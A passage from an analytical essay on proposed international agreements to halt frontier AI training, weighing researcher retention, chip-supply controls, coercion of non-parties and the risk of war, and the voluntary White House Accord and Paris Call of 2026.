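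Paying researchers to stay may work better. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The follow-up post proposes funding positions in safer research, so that a country outside the agreement would have to offer more to recruit people. Paying all 5,000 people a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Some of them earn far more than a million dollars, but a halt would also reduce what the rest of the industry could offer.

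Emigration to a country outside the halt should be less dangerous in AI than in spyware as long as that country is short of chips. But an AI researcher could still look for more efficient algorithms without a large data centre, and an important discovery would let the host country do more with the chips it had. The draft tries to stop such progress among members, but a few emigrants could continue it elsewhere.

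### What control of the chip supply can and cannot do

AI chips depend on very few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of their memory. Belfield argues that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run a chip agreement largely by themselves. Governments never had similar control over the spyware trade. NSO's blacklisting cut it off from American suppliers, but it could still develop Pegasus with its own researchers and ordinary computers.

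Taiwan is an awkward case, since most AI chips come from there and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement on nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A ban on supply does nothing about chips already delivered. Belfield replies that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. This is true during a race, but much less so during a halt, because the MIRI draft bans research into better AI chips. A non-party's old chips would therefore stay competitive until they wore out. The coalition would probably have to wait several years for the full benefit of the supply ban, while a single training run takes only months.

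China's chip production is the second gap. In the MIRI draft, China is a founding member and its chip factories are monitored. If it stayed out or left, it could train models on Huawei's chips, at a higher cost, and supply those chips to other non-parties. China's participation would therefore matter more than most other countries' to a halt that relied on chip denial. Belfield's agreement could start without China, but would then be a much weaker halt.

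Controls on chips also cannot stop anyone from copying weights, and the draft does not stop people from running models they already have. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously advance superintelligence substantially. They acknowledged that members would need more invasive controls if models could automate much of AI research. Models have improved a lot since then. A non-party with a few thousand chips might use a strong copied model to search for better algorithms without breaking any limit on training.

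Belfield acknowledges that denying countries chips encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and home-grown chips. The reply in 2024 was that existing export controls already created these incentives and that diversion was small. That reply is weaker now that Chinese companies have obtained so much computing through smuggling and foreign rentals. Still, the renting was mostly legal, and China was the customer that suppliers most wanted to keep. A small country outside the agreement would have a harder time getting computing with both powers against it.

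### Coercion, fairness and the risk of war

Scher and colleagues say that states that never agreed to a halt should still have to obey it, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that a training run counts as one.

How a government views the penalties for staying outside a halt depends largely on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and a government that accepts this figure may consider the loss of chip imports a mild penalty. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see two stronger countries cutting it off from an important technology. The same disagreement could keep the coalition from forming, since Scher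 and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt in mid-2025.

People inside the coalition have reason to object too. The draft would concentrate chips in monitored sites and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these measures. Scher and colleagues reply that it would be worse to have no agreement, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. They would also keep the monitoring powers narrow and put them under several countries' control. This answer is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but less convincing for a halt that lasts decades.

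Belfield expects critics to say that a chip agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent losing them. Belfield answers that American export controls already restrict the world market, and that an agreement would at least offer excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access.

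The MIRI draft is fairer in one respect, because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. Those two countries would still keep most of the world's chips, the best existing models and their vetoes. A country that joined later would accept limits that the two leaders had adopted only after getting ahead. The 15-seat council in the other MIRI text would reduce this inequality, though five of its seats are reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council.

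The risk of war is the most serious objection. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them, and other countries responded with sanctions. A threat to destroy data centres would therefore be most credible against weak states, while the countries outside the agreement that could best afford frontier training might be the hardest to attack.

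Scher and colleagues answer that force would be a last resort, and that a clear threat should make its use less likely. Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but that promise would not bind the country under attack or its allies outside the agreement. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

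The coalition would also have the weakest evidence about non-parties, where it would be most likely to use force. It might have only satellite images, intercepted messages and informants to show what the chips there were doing. An attack on the wrong site could start a war and give other non-parties a reason to hide their chips. This makes the draft's chip controls and benefits for members a sounder basis for a halt than its military provisions, although the controls and benefits would not stop a rich, determined state that already had enough chips.

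### The voluntary commitments of late 2026

Governments and companies have not agreed to anything like these proposals. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) but does not include a halt. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

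The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They also promise "shutdown mechanisms" (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), but they do not agree to stop frontier training. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth.

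Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Of the five places that Belfield considers essential to controlling the chip supply, only the Netherlands signed.
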